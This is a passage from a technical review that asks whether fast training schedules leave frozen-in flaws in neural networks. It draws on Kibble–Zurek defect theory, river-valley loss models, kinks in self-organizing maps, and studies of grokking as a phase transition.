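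A straight stripe also needs some heat to disappear, because at zero temperature a perfectly straight wall can't move without a flip that raises the energy. In runs slow enough to clear the islands but not the stripes, about 40% of the grids still had a stripe, close to the roughly 34% that earlier researchers had calculated for an instant quench to zero temperature. Diagonal stripes can move even at zero temperature, and their lifetime hardly depended on temperature.

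The Kibble–Zurek signature was hard to see because diagonal stripes were rare and had so little effect on the total energy that the researchers had to count them separately. On a grid with ordinary borders, a diagonal wall also disappeared in a time of about L², leaving a fully ordered grid or a straight wall equally often. A test in neural networks would face both problems. An average such as the loss could hide a rare flaw whose frequency depends on the speed of the transition, and a flaw that became more common with faster training might do so only because there was less time to repair it.

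### A river through a valley

In the usual account of cooling in language models, the network doesn't get stuck. *Through the River* (2025) describes the river-valley model, which Wen and colleagues developed to explain why warmup-stable-decay schedules work. In this model, the loss landscape resembles a winding ravine with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. At a high learning rate, the network moves quickly along the floor but bounces between the walls, which keeps its loss high. When the rate drops, the network bounces less and the loss falls quickly, revealing progress it had already made.

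Liu and colleagues turned this picture into a formula,

loss(x, y) = c(y) + ½ · a(y) · x²

where x is the position across the valley, y the position along the river, c the height of the floor and a the steepness of the walls. If the learning rate η stays constant, the bouncing in one steep direction adds an average of ησ²/4 to the loss, where σ is the strength of the gradient noise. The steepness cancels out, just as heat gives a stiff spring and a soft one the same average energy. In their GPT-2 experiment, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110 times the final learning rate, until the rate fell too low for the network to keep up. From this slope, Liu and colleagues estimated that the model had about 5 million steep directions, 4% of its total.

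In this valley, good cooling takes a manageable amount of time. The schedule that removes the extra loss fastest halves the learning rate at once and then follows

η(t) = (η/2) / (1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη)

For a steepness of 1, the schedule lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 1,000 steps. Under the logarithmic schedules of Geman and Geman or Hajek, lowering the temperature a hundredfold raises the number of steps to its hundredth power, so a search that had taken 1,000 steps would need 10^300. The difference is this large because the valley has no barriers. A network that cools too fast ends up partway up the walls or less far along the river than it could have been. More training at the same final rate would fix both, so neither counts as a frozen-in flaw.

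Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, used the same valley to argue for a partial quench. The Mpemba effect is the observation that a hot object sometimes cools faster than a warm one. In their theory, noise gives the network a preference for wide stretches of the river, as if the height of the floor were

F(y) = c(y) + (η/2) · ln a(y)

If two stretches of the river are at the same height but one has walls four times as steep, the wider stretch has an advantage of about 0.69η. Lowering the learning rate weakens this preference, and the network then slowly adjusts its position along the river. Liu and Hu calculated that a well-chosen high rate before the decay could remove the slowest part of that adjustment. The decay should then be slow enough for the network to settle between the valley walls, but fast enough to leave its position along the river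 nearly unchanged.

This is the clearest way the model lets a fast schedule preserve something from the hot phase. But Liu and Hu offered only theory, and assumed the noise is equally strong in all directions. They also warned that the effect might favor sharper minima and wouldn't necessarily help with unseen data. The model describes a network's loss, so we can't use it to determine whether the preserved position corresponds to a good rule or a bad one.

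The evidence for the valley itself is stronger. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found a similar shape in two models, only one of which was a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Between two checkpoints from late in the constant-rate phase, the loss dipped and then rose. During the decay, the loss fell steadily while the surrounding loss surface became steeper. These measurements followed a few lines through a space with a huge number of directions, so they don't rule out barriers elsewhere.

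### Are there traps to escape from?

Large networks may have few barriers. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that curved paths of low loss connect solutions from separate training runs, even where the loss is high along the straight line between them. They also cite Nguyen's proof that, in sufficiently large networks of a common type, a path leads from any setting of the weights to the lowest training loss without ever rising above the starting loss. In Hajek's terms, d* would be zero. However, such a path can be very hard for random motion to find among millions of directions.

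Even slow cooling may not prevent misgeneralization, because the cooling theorems guarantee only the lowest training loss, and a network that has learned a wrong rule may already have reached it. If two rules fit the training data equally well, even perfect annealing may end with the wrong one. Weight decay can separate the two rules by adding a penalty for large weights, and a barrier between them could then trap the network in the rule with the higher total loss. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) mentions earlier work that models grokking in this way, as a thermal escape from a metastable state.

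Training can also be compared to glass, which gets stuck without settling into an orderly pattern. As a liquid approaches the glass transition, its relaxation time grows enormously and its particles rattle in cages formed by their neighbors. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for this behavior in about 10,000 small networks, most of them trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. When measuring movement, they replaced the batch noise with artificial thermal noise at a chosen temperature.

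The networks showed no cages, and their relaxation time did not grow without limit at any temperature above zero. In networks too small to fit all the data, and in networks with an L2 penalty, the weights took longer to move noticeably as the temperature T fell. This time grew as 1/T and then leveled off. At low temperatures, these networks resembled glass in two ways. Some weights were much more mobile than others, and the networks changed more slowly the longer they had been training, which physicists call ageing. Networks large enough to fit all the data showed no ageing. Kerr Winter and Janssen think these networks sit on plateaus where nothing holds them in place.

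These results count against a general freezing of the weights, but they are less informative about whether networks get stuck on wrong rules. The main measure was the time before a tenth of the weights had moved by more than a small threshold, at most 1/300 of their typical spread. Weights could move that far without changing the network's answers. One sign of trapping appeared near a boundary in the L2 penalty. Below it the networks had many minima, and above it only one, with all weights at zero. Near the boundary, a few networks landed in a poor minimum and stayed there for a long time. The penalty was fixed in each run, so the experiments didn't test whether changing it slowly would have avoided the trap.

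### Noise that isn't heat

Kerr Winter and Janssen avoided ordinary batch noise in these measurements because they consider it "highly unphysical". Their concern is the main objection to treating training as cooling. In simple models of heat, noise shakes a system equally in every direction, whatever state the system is in. The frequencies exp(−J/T) depend on this uniformity, and the Arrhenius law and the annealing theorems rest on similar assumptions.

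Batch noise comes from differences between training examples, so it is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the network learns. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) describes it as a fluctuation of the landscape, since each batch has a slightly different one. Huang and Deng point out that the noise tends to be strongest in steep directions, which makes narrow minima easier to leave than wide ones. In the Arrhenius law, the height of the barrier dominates the waiting time, but in a network the width of the minimum can also matter a great deal. An estimate of the waiting time based on height alone could be much too long or much too short.

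The strength of the noise can also change during a transition while the learning rate stays constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studied simplified networks that learn the parts of a task one at a time, in separate jumps. The noise associated with each part peaked just before the network learned it. So lowering the learning rate smoothly through such a jump doesn't necessarily lower the effective temperature smoothly.

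A successful formula from thermodynamics also doesn't prove that the noise is thermal. Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived a relation for training from the physics of an ideal gas, and it held to within about 3% in ResNet-18, an image classifier. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) later showed that the relation follows from a symmetry of the training process and would hold without thermal equilibrium. Similarly, the straight-line fit for GPT-2 shows that a lower learning rate reduces the bouncing, but it provides little evidence about how networks cross barriers.

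Dong tested more directly whether training has a temperature. In a thermal system, one temperature sets both how much a quantity fluctuates and how strongly it responds to a small push. Dong checked six ordinary settings of SGD, including the learning rate, and none behaved this way. Adding equally strong random noise to every weight provided a working temperature, which Dong used to dissolve and re-form circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) in small two-layer language models. Like a change of batch size, added noise would let an experimenter vary the speed of cooling without shortening the training steps.

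## Is there a learning system that keeps real topological defects?

Self-organizing maps, a family of neural networks, can keep topological defects in the literal sense. A self-organizing map arranges data on a line or grid of units so that similar items land near each other. Training can leave it with regions that are each well ordered but don't match where they meet, and some of these mismatches have lasted through millions of further training steps. It is less clear whether faster training causes more of them, because most of the experiments kept the relevant setting constant.

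### How the map puts itself in order

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map in the early 1980s as a simplified model of how the brain lays out sensory information. *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) describes later uses in industry, finance and the management of large document collections.

Each unit has a fixed place on the grid and an adjustable set of numbers, its reference vector, in the same format as the data. In a map of cars, a reference vector could hold a weight and a horsepower. At each training step, the computer picks a data point x and finds the unit whose reference vector is closest to it. This unit is the winner, c. The reference vector m_i of every unit i then moves toward x:

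m_i(next) = m_i(now) + α · h(i, c) · (x − m_i(now))

Here α is the learning rate. The neighborhood function h makes the winner move most and units farther away on the grid move less. The usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve,

h(i, c) = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is the distance on the grid between unit i and the winner, and the width σ sets how far an update reaches. The winner closes a fraction α of its gap to x. A unit at distance σ closes 61% of that fraction, and a unit at distance 3σ only about 1%. Because neighbors move together, they end up representing similar data.

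When the data are single numbers between 0 and 1 and the units form a line, the reference vectors in an ordered map either rise or fall steadily along the line, and both arrangements are equally good. If they end up rising along one stretch and falling along the next, the peak between the two stretches is a kink. A two-dimensional grid can instead have a twist, like a net held still at one end and turned over at the other. Either defect makes the map misleading, because similar data points can land on units that are far apart.

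### A kink that wanders and a twist that stays

*Self-Organizing Maps with Asymmetric Neighborhood Function* (Aoki and Aoyagi, 2007) measured how long a kink lasts. The simulation started with a line of 1,000 units whose reference vectors rose from 0 at one end to 1 in the middle and fell back to 0 at the other end, plus a little random noise. It kept σ at 50 units and α at 0.05. The small defects caused by the noise vanished within 1,000 steps, but the central kink was still near the middle after 10,000 steps and took about 18,000 to disappear.

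A single kink can disappear only by moving off the end of the line. With a Gaussian, which is symmetric around the winner, each move is equally likely to go left or right. The kink therefore diffuses. Its typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of moves, so it needs about N² moves to reach the end of a line of N units. It moves only when a unit close to it wins, which happens in roughly one step out of N, so with σ fixed the total time grows as N³. The simulations gave an exponent of 2.99.

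Aoki and Aoyagi then made the neighborhood function asymmetric, so that an update reached farther on one side of the winner than on the other, with effective widths of 75 and 33 units. The kink then drifted steadily, so it needed only about N moves, and the total time grew roughly as N² (the measured exponent was 1.91). The 1,000-unit line was fully ordered within 3,000 steps. The asymmetry also distorted the map, spacing the reference vectors unevenly although the data were uniform. Reversing the direction every 3,000 steps and gradually reducing the asymmetry removed the distortion and kept the gain in speed.

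The researchers had planted that kink, but kinks also formed on their own. In 10,000 runs from random starting values, the ordering times with the symmetric function fell into two groups. The slow group, in which kinks had appeared during training, took about 15,900 steps on average, close to the 17,000 for a planted kink. More training at the same settings removed all of these kinks, so they caused long delays rather than permanent flaws.

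Defects are harder to remove in two dimensions. In *Asymmetric neighborhood functions accelerate ordering process of self-organizing maps* (2011), Ota, Aoki and colleagues planted a twist in the middle of a 30 × 30 grid and trained it on points from a square, with σ fixed at 4. The twist moved around near its starting place but was still there after 10 million steps. An asymmetric neighborhood removed it in all 30 runs within 24,000 steps. When training started from random values instead, about 40% of 1,000 runs still had defects after 96,000 steps. An asymmetric neighborhood whose direction slowly rotated put all of those maps in order. The rotation helped because an asymmetry that always points the same way is slow to remove twists that lie in certain directions.

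These twists meet two of the requirements for a frozen-in flaw, because they survive further training at the same settings and affect what the user sees. The experiments don't show whether they meet the remaining requirement, dependence on speed, because σ stayed the same throughout each run. A random start with a narrow neighborhood resembles an instant quench. Testing whether a slower passage would have helped would require starting with a wide neighborhood and narrowing it at different rates.

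### Room to untangle

The number of defects also depends on how many dimensions the data spread over. A string can get past itself in three dimensions but not when it is confined to a tabletop. Ota and colleagues used a known mathematical result to argue that lasting crossings shouldn't occur if the data spread evenly over at least 2D + 1 dimensions, where D is the dimension of the map. For a line of units, that means three dimensions. When they trained a line on points filling a cube, no defects formed, even with the symmetric function.

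Real data often have many measurements but lie close to a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions. Ota and colleagues imitated this by confining the points to a thin curved sheet inside the cube. Once the sheet was thinner than about 0.07 of the cube's side, some maps kept defects. They also trained a line of 45 units on 398 cars, using each car's engine displacement, horsepower, weight and acceleration. The cars lay roughly along a single curve, but the line typically folded back on itself when trained with the symmetric function. The asymmetric function produced an ordered line much more often.

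Asymmetry did not help when the data curved too sharply. On one strongly wavy surface, every map ended up with shortcuts across the gaps between the folds, whichever function the researchers used. Training speed may have little to do with such mistakes, since the shape of the data is enough to cause them.

### Starting with a wide neighborhood

People who train these maps rarely start with a narrow σ. Kohonen recommends starting at about half the diameter of the grid and shrinking σ to a small fraction of that over about 1,000 steps, while the overall order develops. The fine adjustment that follows takes about ten times as many steps. Kohonen also recommends laying the reference vectors out in order before training, along the two directions in which the data vary most, which leaves few tangles to remove and can speed up training by orders of magnitude.

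Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, give part of the reason for starting with a wide neighborhood. According to Aoki and Aoyagi, they proved that a line of units has no metastable states if the neighborhood function is convex, by which they meant dome-shaped. With other shapes, training can get stuck in a badly ordered map. A Gaussian is dome-shaped only within a distance σ of its peak, so it has the right shape over the whole line only if σ is large. Kurimo (1997), in *Asymptotic density of the SOM units*, notes that metastable states can lengthen the ordering time by orders of magnitude if the neighborhood is too narrow throughout training. Kurimo advises starting wide, shrinking gradually, and going very slowly once an update reaches hardly any neighbors.

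A wide neighborhood also clears kinks quickly. Aoki and Aoyagi found that the time to remove a kink grows as the cube of N/σ. For their line of 1,000 units, widening σ from 50 to 500 would cut the time from 18,000 steps to about 18, if the law holds that far. But a wide neighborhood averages out fine structure in the data, so σ has to shrink eventually.

Given the cube law, the speed of shrinking should matter. If σ halves every τ steps, the time needed to remove a kink grows eightfold over each such period. A kink still present when this time exceeds τ will probably be stranded. For 1,000 units, the removal time reaches τ at a width of about 130 if τ is 1,000 steps, and at about 60 if τ is 10,000. The reasoning is similar to the freeze-out argument for cooling matter, although the estimate relies on runs in which σ never changed.

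The effect should also have a limit. Ota and colleagues point out that once a map is ordered, it stays ordered. If the last kink disappears while the neighborhood is still wide, σ can then shrink quickly without trapping any defects, at least until the neighborhood becomes very narrow. This may be why Kohonen considers the exact form of the schedule "not crucial" as long as σ starts large and decreases gradually.

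### What happens when σ shrinks at different rates?

*Monitoring topographic maps* (Vegas-Azcárate, Gautama and Van Hulle, 2005) makes the strongest claim about speed, that the rate of shrinking "controls almost completely" whether a map untangles. The paper treats the result of infinitely slow training as the ideal, but it doesn't report how many defects remained at different rates. Its procedure repeats the training with slower and slower shrinking, but each run starts from a map that has already been untangled at a constant width. The procedure was designed to find the best width at which to stop, so we can learn little from it about how speed affects untangling.

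Their results show that a map can also lose its order late in training. A 10 × 10 map trained with a related algorithm was untangled and fitted unseen data best after about 1,250 of 10,000 passes through the data. As σ continued to fall, the map became disorganized and fitted unseen data worse, while its fit to the training data kept improving. The problem was that σ ended too low, so shrinking it more slowly to the same final value might not have prevented the disorder. Kohonen similarly advises keeping σ above about half the spacing between units.

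Large training steps can also damage an ordered map. In *Investigation of topographical stability of the concave and convex Self-Organizing Map variant*, Molle and Claussen (2006) shrank σ slowly at a low learning rate, then held σ constant and raised the learning rate until defects appeared. When σ was below about 0.3 of the grid spacing, defects appeared at much lower learning rates.

Siddiqui and Georgiadis (2019) found the opposite problem at low learning rates in *Global Collaboration through Local Interaction in Competitive Learning*. They let each update reach only the winner's immediate neighbors and compared ten learning rates, each constant for the whole run. From random starts, lower rates left more maps tangled, and the more complicated folds appeared only at low rates. This fits the idea that a cold system gets stuck more easily, but the maps trained at low rates also moved in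 shorter steps, so they may simply have needed more time. That explanation is less likely because the tangles persisted for thousands of rounds of training, each with ten data points per unit.

The units' starting positions mattered more than the learning rate. When Siddiqui and Georgiadis started all the units at a single point, no map tangled at any learning rate. A very wide neighborhood has a similar effect, because it pulls all the reference vectors toward the middle of the data. The map can then spread out as σ shrinks, without having to undo a random arrangement.

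### How closely the map matches the physics

The map's design meets one of the four conditions behind the Kibble–Zurek prediction, that interactions are local. Each update mainly affects units near the winner, so distant parts of a large grid can settle separately. Interactions aren't entirely local, because the computer compares all the units to find the winner. And when σ is half the width of the grid, no parts of the grid are far enough apart to settle separately. Kohonen's wide starting σ therefore prevents defects partly by making the map too small, relative to σ, to hold several independent regions.

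The map also has several equally good ordered states. A line of units represents the data just as well when reversed, and a square grid has eight equally good versions, counting rotations and mirror images. The engineer changes σ from outside on a fixed schedule, as the theory requires.

It is less clear whether the map goes through a continuous transition. Vegas-Azcárate and colleagues mention two kinds of transition as σ shrinks, one of them caused by a mismatch between the shapes of the grid and the data. If the data have more dimensions than the grid, for example, the map can fold to cover the extra ones. *Time Behavior of Topological Ordering in Self-Organizing Feature Mapping* (Der, Herrmann and Villmann, 1997) calculates how the map fluctuates when this mismatch is below a critical value and compares the results with simulations. It also gives the time and length scales of the map's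 development on both sides of that value, partly to help design better cooling schedules. Kibble–Zurek predictions are built from such scales, so a researcher could try to derive one for the map and test it by shrinking σ at different speeds and counting the defects.

Annealing theory is harder to apply because it assumes that the system minimizes some quantity, and Kohonen notes that nobody has shown that the original step-by-step rule does this. A stuck map is therefore not necessarily trapped behind an energy barrier.

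A twist in the map counts as a defect only because the map's designer decided in advance which units are neighbors. Most deep networks have no comparable spatial layout, so it isn't obvious what a twist in one of them would be.

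## Does network training meet the conditions of the defect theory?

Ordinary deep networks clearly meet only one of the four conditions behind the Kibble–Zurek prediction: they have many equally good states. Their parts mostly don't interact locally, researchers disagree about whether grokking is a continuous transition, and engineers usually don't ramp any setting during grokking. Fast training could still harm a network that fails these conditions, but the Kibble–Zurek formula couldn't predict how much.

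### What kind of transition is grokking?

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and the old and new states can coexist, like ice and water. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) argued in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is such a transition. They studied two-layer networks trained, with added random noise, to imitate another network called the teacher. In their account, memorizing and generalizing are separate minima of the free energy, a quantity that weighs a low loss against the number of weight settings that achieve it. A network has to cross a barrier to get from one minimum to the other. After grokking, its state resembles the mixed phase of a first-order transition, and its internal representation of the teacher differs sharply from the earlier one.

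Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a barrier and found none. They used a one-layer transformer and arithmetic modulo 67, with half the table as training data. For each combination of training loss and accuracy on held-back entries, they estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that give that combination. A barrier would appear as a band of low entropy between the memorizing and generalizing networks, but there was none for x + y or x² + y, the two tasks that showed grokking. The accuracy of the highest-entropy networks also changed smoothly with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition should produce a jump.

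They concluded that a network that has memorized its data is more like a glass formed by rapid cooling. Ordinary training lowered the loss quickly but left the network far less accurate than the highest-entropy networks with the same loss. Grokking was then the network's slow relaxation toward those highest-entropy networks. When they held the overall size of the weights constant, which largely removes grokking, the network stayed close to the highest-entropy curve throughout training.

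The "cooling" in this comparison is the fall in training loss, which is a result of training, not a setting anyone controls. The entropy map also has only two coordinates, so it could miss a barrier in some other direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel used different networks and data, which may explain the disagreement.

A follow-up suggests that grokking may leave part of this relaxation unfinished. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that both added perfectly modulo 67. One came from 120 passes of ordinary training, the other from a 120-million-step sampling run that searched for high-entropy networks. Both were then trained to memorize 500 random examples while still training on the original set. Accuracy on the held-back sums fell to about 75% in the ordinary network and 95% in the high-entropy one. A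 frozen-in flaw might cause this kind of hidden difference. However, the two methods and run lengths were very different, and the sampling used the held-back answers as a guide, so the result can't be attributed to speed.

Other researchers describe grokking as a critical phenomenon, which would make it more like a continuous transition. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) solved two simple models of grokking exactly and derived their critical exponents. Kibble–Zurek predictions start from such exponents. They also present evidence that grokking in their set-up happens because the rule being learned is local.

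Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measured how far a disturbance spreads through the gradients during training. The weights sat on an artificial network of links, and any weight whose gradient was among the largest tenth passed part of it to its neighbors. This could set off an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grew with the number of weights N as

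s_max ∝ N^D

The exponent D rose from about 0.90 before the abrupt change to about 1.20 after it, while random gradients gave 0.99. With ten times as many weights, the largest avalanche would be about 8 times as large before the change and about 16 times as large after it. Wang calls the crossing of D = 1 a "dimensional" transition.

The task in these experiments had only four examples, all used for training, so the change was an abrupt improvement in learning rather than delayed generalization. Wang reports that a companion study found the same pattern in modular addition. The learning rate stayed at 0.5 throughout, and the proposed mechanism is self-organized criticality, in which a system reaches its critical point by itself, as a growing sandpile does. If Wang is right, grokking has a critical point, but engineers still have no ramp time to choose.

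### A test with larger and larger tables

A real transition looks blurred in a small system. Physicists therefore repeat the measurement on larger systems and check whether the change sharpens around one fixed point. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, did this for addition modulo p. They treated p as the size of the system and varied f, the fraction of the addition table used for training. Their order parameter compares the five strongest patterns in the network's internal activity with all the others:

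m = log(variation in the top five patterns / variation in the rest)

This number is small when the activity is spread over many patterns and grows when a few dominate. A broad sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, and a finer one covered six from 149 to 397, with 50 networks for each combination of p and f.

The change in m became sharper as p grew. A statistic describing how m varies between runs had nearly the same value for all sizes at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the broad sweep and 0.42 in the finer one, which is a standard sign of a transition. The peak in run-to-run variation also kept growing with p. For the finer sweep, the usual conversion gave odds of about 4,400 to 1 for continued growth over leveling off, but that comparison used only six sizes and one formula for leveling off.

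The evidence on whether the transition was continuous or first-order was mixed, and Bi and colleagues left the question open. Results from the broad sweep leaned toward a continuous transition. At the two largest sizes in the finer sweep, the same statistic turned negative, which points toward a first-order one. But the 50 runs formed only one group, when they should have formed two if both states coexisted.

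They argue that a shared crossing fits a transition better than it fits general glassy slowness. Training time could still play a part, because they stopped training after at most 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues found that grokking takes steeply longer as the training set approaches its smallest workable size, so some networks near the boundary may have been stopped before they grokked. The experiment also locates the boundary by comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, not by following one network across it. A single run that groks at a fixed f may behave differently.

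All these studies used small networks and simple tasks, and they measured different things. It is still unclear whether grokking is a continuous transition, which the defect theory requires.

### Defects in a transition that jumps

If grokking turned out to be first-order, the speed of passage could still matter. Suzuki and Zurek (2023), in *Topological defect formation in a phase transition with tunable order*, extended the theory to transitions that are partly continuous and partly first-order. They used their simulated line of balls in valleys and added a term to the shape of the valley:

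V(φ) = (φ⁴ − 2εφ²)/8 − c·|φ|³/3

Here φ is the order parameter, and ε rises steadily through zero as before. With c = 0, the transition is continuous. With c above zero, two new valleys appear while ε is still negative, each separated from the old valley by a barrier. Random kicks can carry a small patch of the line over the barrier, and the patch then spreads. This process, called nucleation, is how bubbles form in boiling water. As ε approaches zero, the barrier vanishes, and any part of the line still in the old state changes as it would in a continuous transition.

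The total number of defects is a weighted sum,

n = F · n_nuc + (1 − F) · n_KZ

where F is the fraction of the line that changed by nucleation, n_nuc is the number of defects nucleation would produce, and n_KZ is the Kibble–Zurek number. In a fast ramp, patches have no time to cross the barrier, so F is close to zero and the usual power law holds. In a slow ramp, F grows and the power law fails. The table gives three cases with the same ramp time of 2,048, where θ is the temperature.

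| Barrier strength c | Temperature θ | Fraction changed by nucleation | Predicted gap from the Kibble–Zurek number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 1.75 | 0.007 | 1 | 66% |

Ramp speed still affects how many defects nucleation leaves. For c = 1 and θ = 0.01, Suzuki and Zurek fitted n_nuc ≈ 144ε + 74, which gives about 60 defects if nucleation happens at ε = −0.1 and about 31 at ε = −0.3. A slower ramp allows more nucleation early on, when patches are rare and can grow large before they meet.

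For networks, this means that a power law measured only in fast schedules wouldn't prove that grokking is continuous, and a failed power law in slow schedules wouldn't prove that speed is harmless. But the extension relaxes only the condition on the kind of transition. The simulated line still has local interactions, two equally good states and a steady ramp imposed from outside.

### When every part is connected to every other

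In *Annealing Dynamics of Regular Rotor Networks*, Grabarits, Sammartino and del Campo (2025) used simulations to study how interactions beyond immediate neighbors affect the Kibble–Zurek power law. They placed up to 401 rotors, arrows that turn in a plane, around a ring. Each rotor interacted equally with the r nearest rotors on each side. During the ramp, they weakened an outside field that held all the arrows in one direction and strengthened the interactions. The arrows then formed domains pointing in one of two opposite directions, with kinks where mismatched domains met.

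The result depended on the connectance, the share of all the other rotors that each rotor interacts with directly:

c = 2r/(N − 1)

| Connectance | Links per rotor in a ring of 401 | How kinks decrease with a slower ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.15 | Up to about 60 | Kibble–Zurek power law, τ_Q^(−1/4) with strong friction |
| About 0.15 to 0.5 | About 60 to 200 | Steeply, with no common formula |
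| Above about 0.5 | More than about 200 | Exponentially |

An exponential decrease makes defects much easier to avoid. If a certain amount of extra ramp time removes 90% of the kinks, the same amount again removes 90% of the rest. Under the power law, each 90% cut requires a ramp 10,000 times longer. Wider interactions also shorten the ramp needed to leave no kinks. In the power-law range with strong friction, the length of this ramp scales as N⁴/r⁵, so doubling r makes it 32 times shorter.

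In a fully connected layer of a neural network, every unit receives a signal from every unit in the layer before, so units in the same layer have no particular neighbors and there is no distance for order to spread across. The number of connections alone doesn't rule out distance in the network as a whole, because a stack of 12 equally wide layers directly links only about 15% of all pairs of units. But training couples the weights more tightly than the wiring suggests, since the gradient for each weight depends on the error of the whole network. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, connect nearby points of an image, but they use the same weights at every point, so they can't learn different rules for distant parts of the image.

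Most deep networks therefore don't meet the condition that interactions be local. If the rotor result applies to them, they should rarely keep mismatched regions unless training passes through the transition very quickly. This is only an analogy, because the rotors had links of equal strength and a known continuous transition, while a network's weights differ in strength and change as it learns. Depth is the best candidate for a local direction in a deep network, because each layer passes signals mainly to the next.

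### Many equally good networks

Reordering the units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, so networks easily meet the condition of having several equally good states.

These states are less likely to produce defects than the plus and minus states of a magnet. A defect needs two different ordered states in the same system, but reordering a network's units gives the same network. Grokking also doesn't have to determine the units' order, because their random starting weights already make them different from one another.

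Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, proved that the same symmetry limits what training can do. They treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay together. If the updates also vary smoothly with the weights, two units that are close receive nearly equal updates. The distance d between any two units then obeys

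(1 − ηK) · d ≤ d(next) ≤ (1 + ηK) · d

where η is the learning rate and K limits how quickly the update changes as the weights change. For plain gradient descent, K is the steepest curvature of the loss. If ηK is 0.5, two units can lose at most half the distance between them in one step, so they never quite meet. Once η reaches the critical value 1/K, the lower limit falls to zero and units can merge. They can't split at any learning rate, because the upper limit keeps identical units identical.

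Below the critical learning rate, training therefore preserves the topology of the set of units, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending, such as separate pieces and holes. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with small networks whose units started spread over a surface with two holes. Training with small steps bent the surface but kept the holes, while training with large steps could destroy them. In another test, the units started on a sphere, and training with small steps again preserved the topology while the network learned to recognize handwritten digits well.

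The researchers planted the holes, much as the twists were planted in the self-organizing map experiments. In a network of ordinary size with random starting weights, the units are separate points, and the theorem shows only that they stay separate below the critical rate. It doesn't connect a preserved topology with a wrong rule. It does show that once two units merge, training can't separate them. Merging simplifies the network and reduces what it can represent, so it could remove useless complexity or useful capacity, depending on the task.

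### A domain wall that does useful work

In *Topological defects propagate information in deep neural networks*, Iqbal and Welling describe a network with a real topological defect. Their toy model, inspired by coupled oscillators, applies similar operations from layer to layer and solves a simple image task. Its internal signals can settle into either of two equally good states, and a domain wall forms where regions in different states meet. The wall is stable enough to carry information through the layers, which may make training easier.

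Adding noise at each layer of the trained network made the ordered states disappear at a continuous transition. Near that transition, the network's error showed signs of the size-dependent patterns that physicists see at critical points. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) also suggests that topological defects could keep signals stable in deep networks.

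This wall is the closest match in a deep network to a physical defect, but it exists in the signals that pass through the layers as the network processes an image, whereas a flaw frozen in by a training schedule would have to be in the weights. The wall is also useful, so removing it would presumably make the network worse. The experiment shows that deep networks can contain topological defects, but not that fast training creates them.

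### What is being ramped?

Grokking usually resembles the freezing of supercooled water more than steady cooling. Supercooled water can stay liquid below its freezing point for a while and then freeze suddenly, with no further change in temperature. Power and colleagues, Bi and colleagues, and Wang all kept their training settings fixed. The weights changed, but no outside setting passed through a critical value, so the ramp time τ_Q is undefined for these runs.

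A long delay at fixed settings can occur without a barrier or noise. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed noise-free training with a small, constant weight decay of strength λ. The network first fits its training data quickly. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins a slow drift toward solutions with smaller weights, which could account for the late improvement on unseen examples. In ordinary gradient descent, this is roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001, the drift would begin after about 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and 100,000 for λ = 0.01. Raising λ can therefore make grokking happen sooner, but it also changes which solutions training favors, so it isn't equivalent to a faster ramp between the same two states. The theory can't explain every case, because the most dramatic example in Power and colleagues' paper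 used no weight decay.

A schedule supplies a ramp if it moves a setting past a value where the network's long-run state changes, and does so while the network can still respond. In a warmup-stable-decay run, the learning rate is constant during the long middle stage, so an abrupt change there involves no learning-rate ramp. An abrupt change during the final decay might involve one.

The amount of training data could serve as the control too. Bi and colleagues' boundary lies near 40% of the addition table. For addition modulo 97, an experimenter could cross it by starting with 30% of the 9,409 entries and adding about 1,900 more to reach 50%, over either a thousand steps or a hundred thousand. The strength of an L2 penalty is another option, because Kerr Winter and Janssen found a boundary above which the only minimum has all weights at zero. Lowering the penalty through that boundary would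 be a ramp in the physicist's sense, and the experimenter could vary its speed.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues provides a possible critical value for the learning rate, 1/K. They suggest that a high rate early in training lets the network explore different topologies, and that a later decay keeps it within one of them. A fast decay would then leave less time for units to merge, so the network might keep complexity that a slower decay would have removed. But lowering the learning rate doesn't necessarily take it below the critical value, because K changes as well. Gradient descent often moves toward regions where K is about 2/η, which is twice the curvature at which merging becomes possible. If the learning rate halves and K then doubles, the learning rate is still the same multiple of the critical value. An experimenter would have to track K during the decay to know whether the learning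 rate had crossed the critical value.

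## Does the speed of training change what a network ends up with after grokking?

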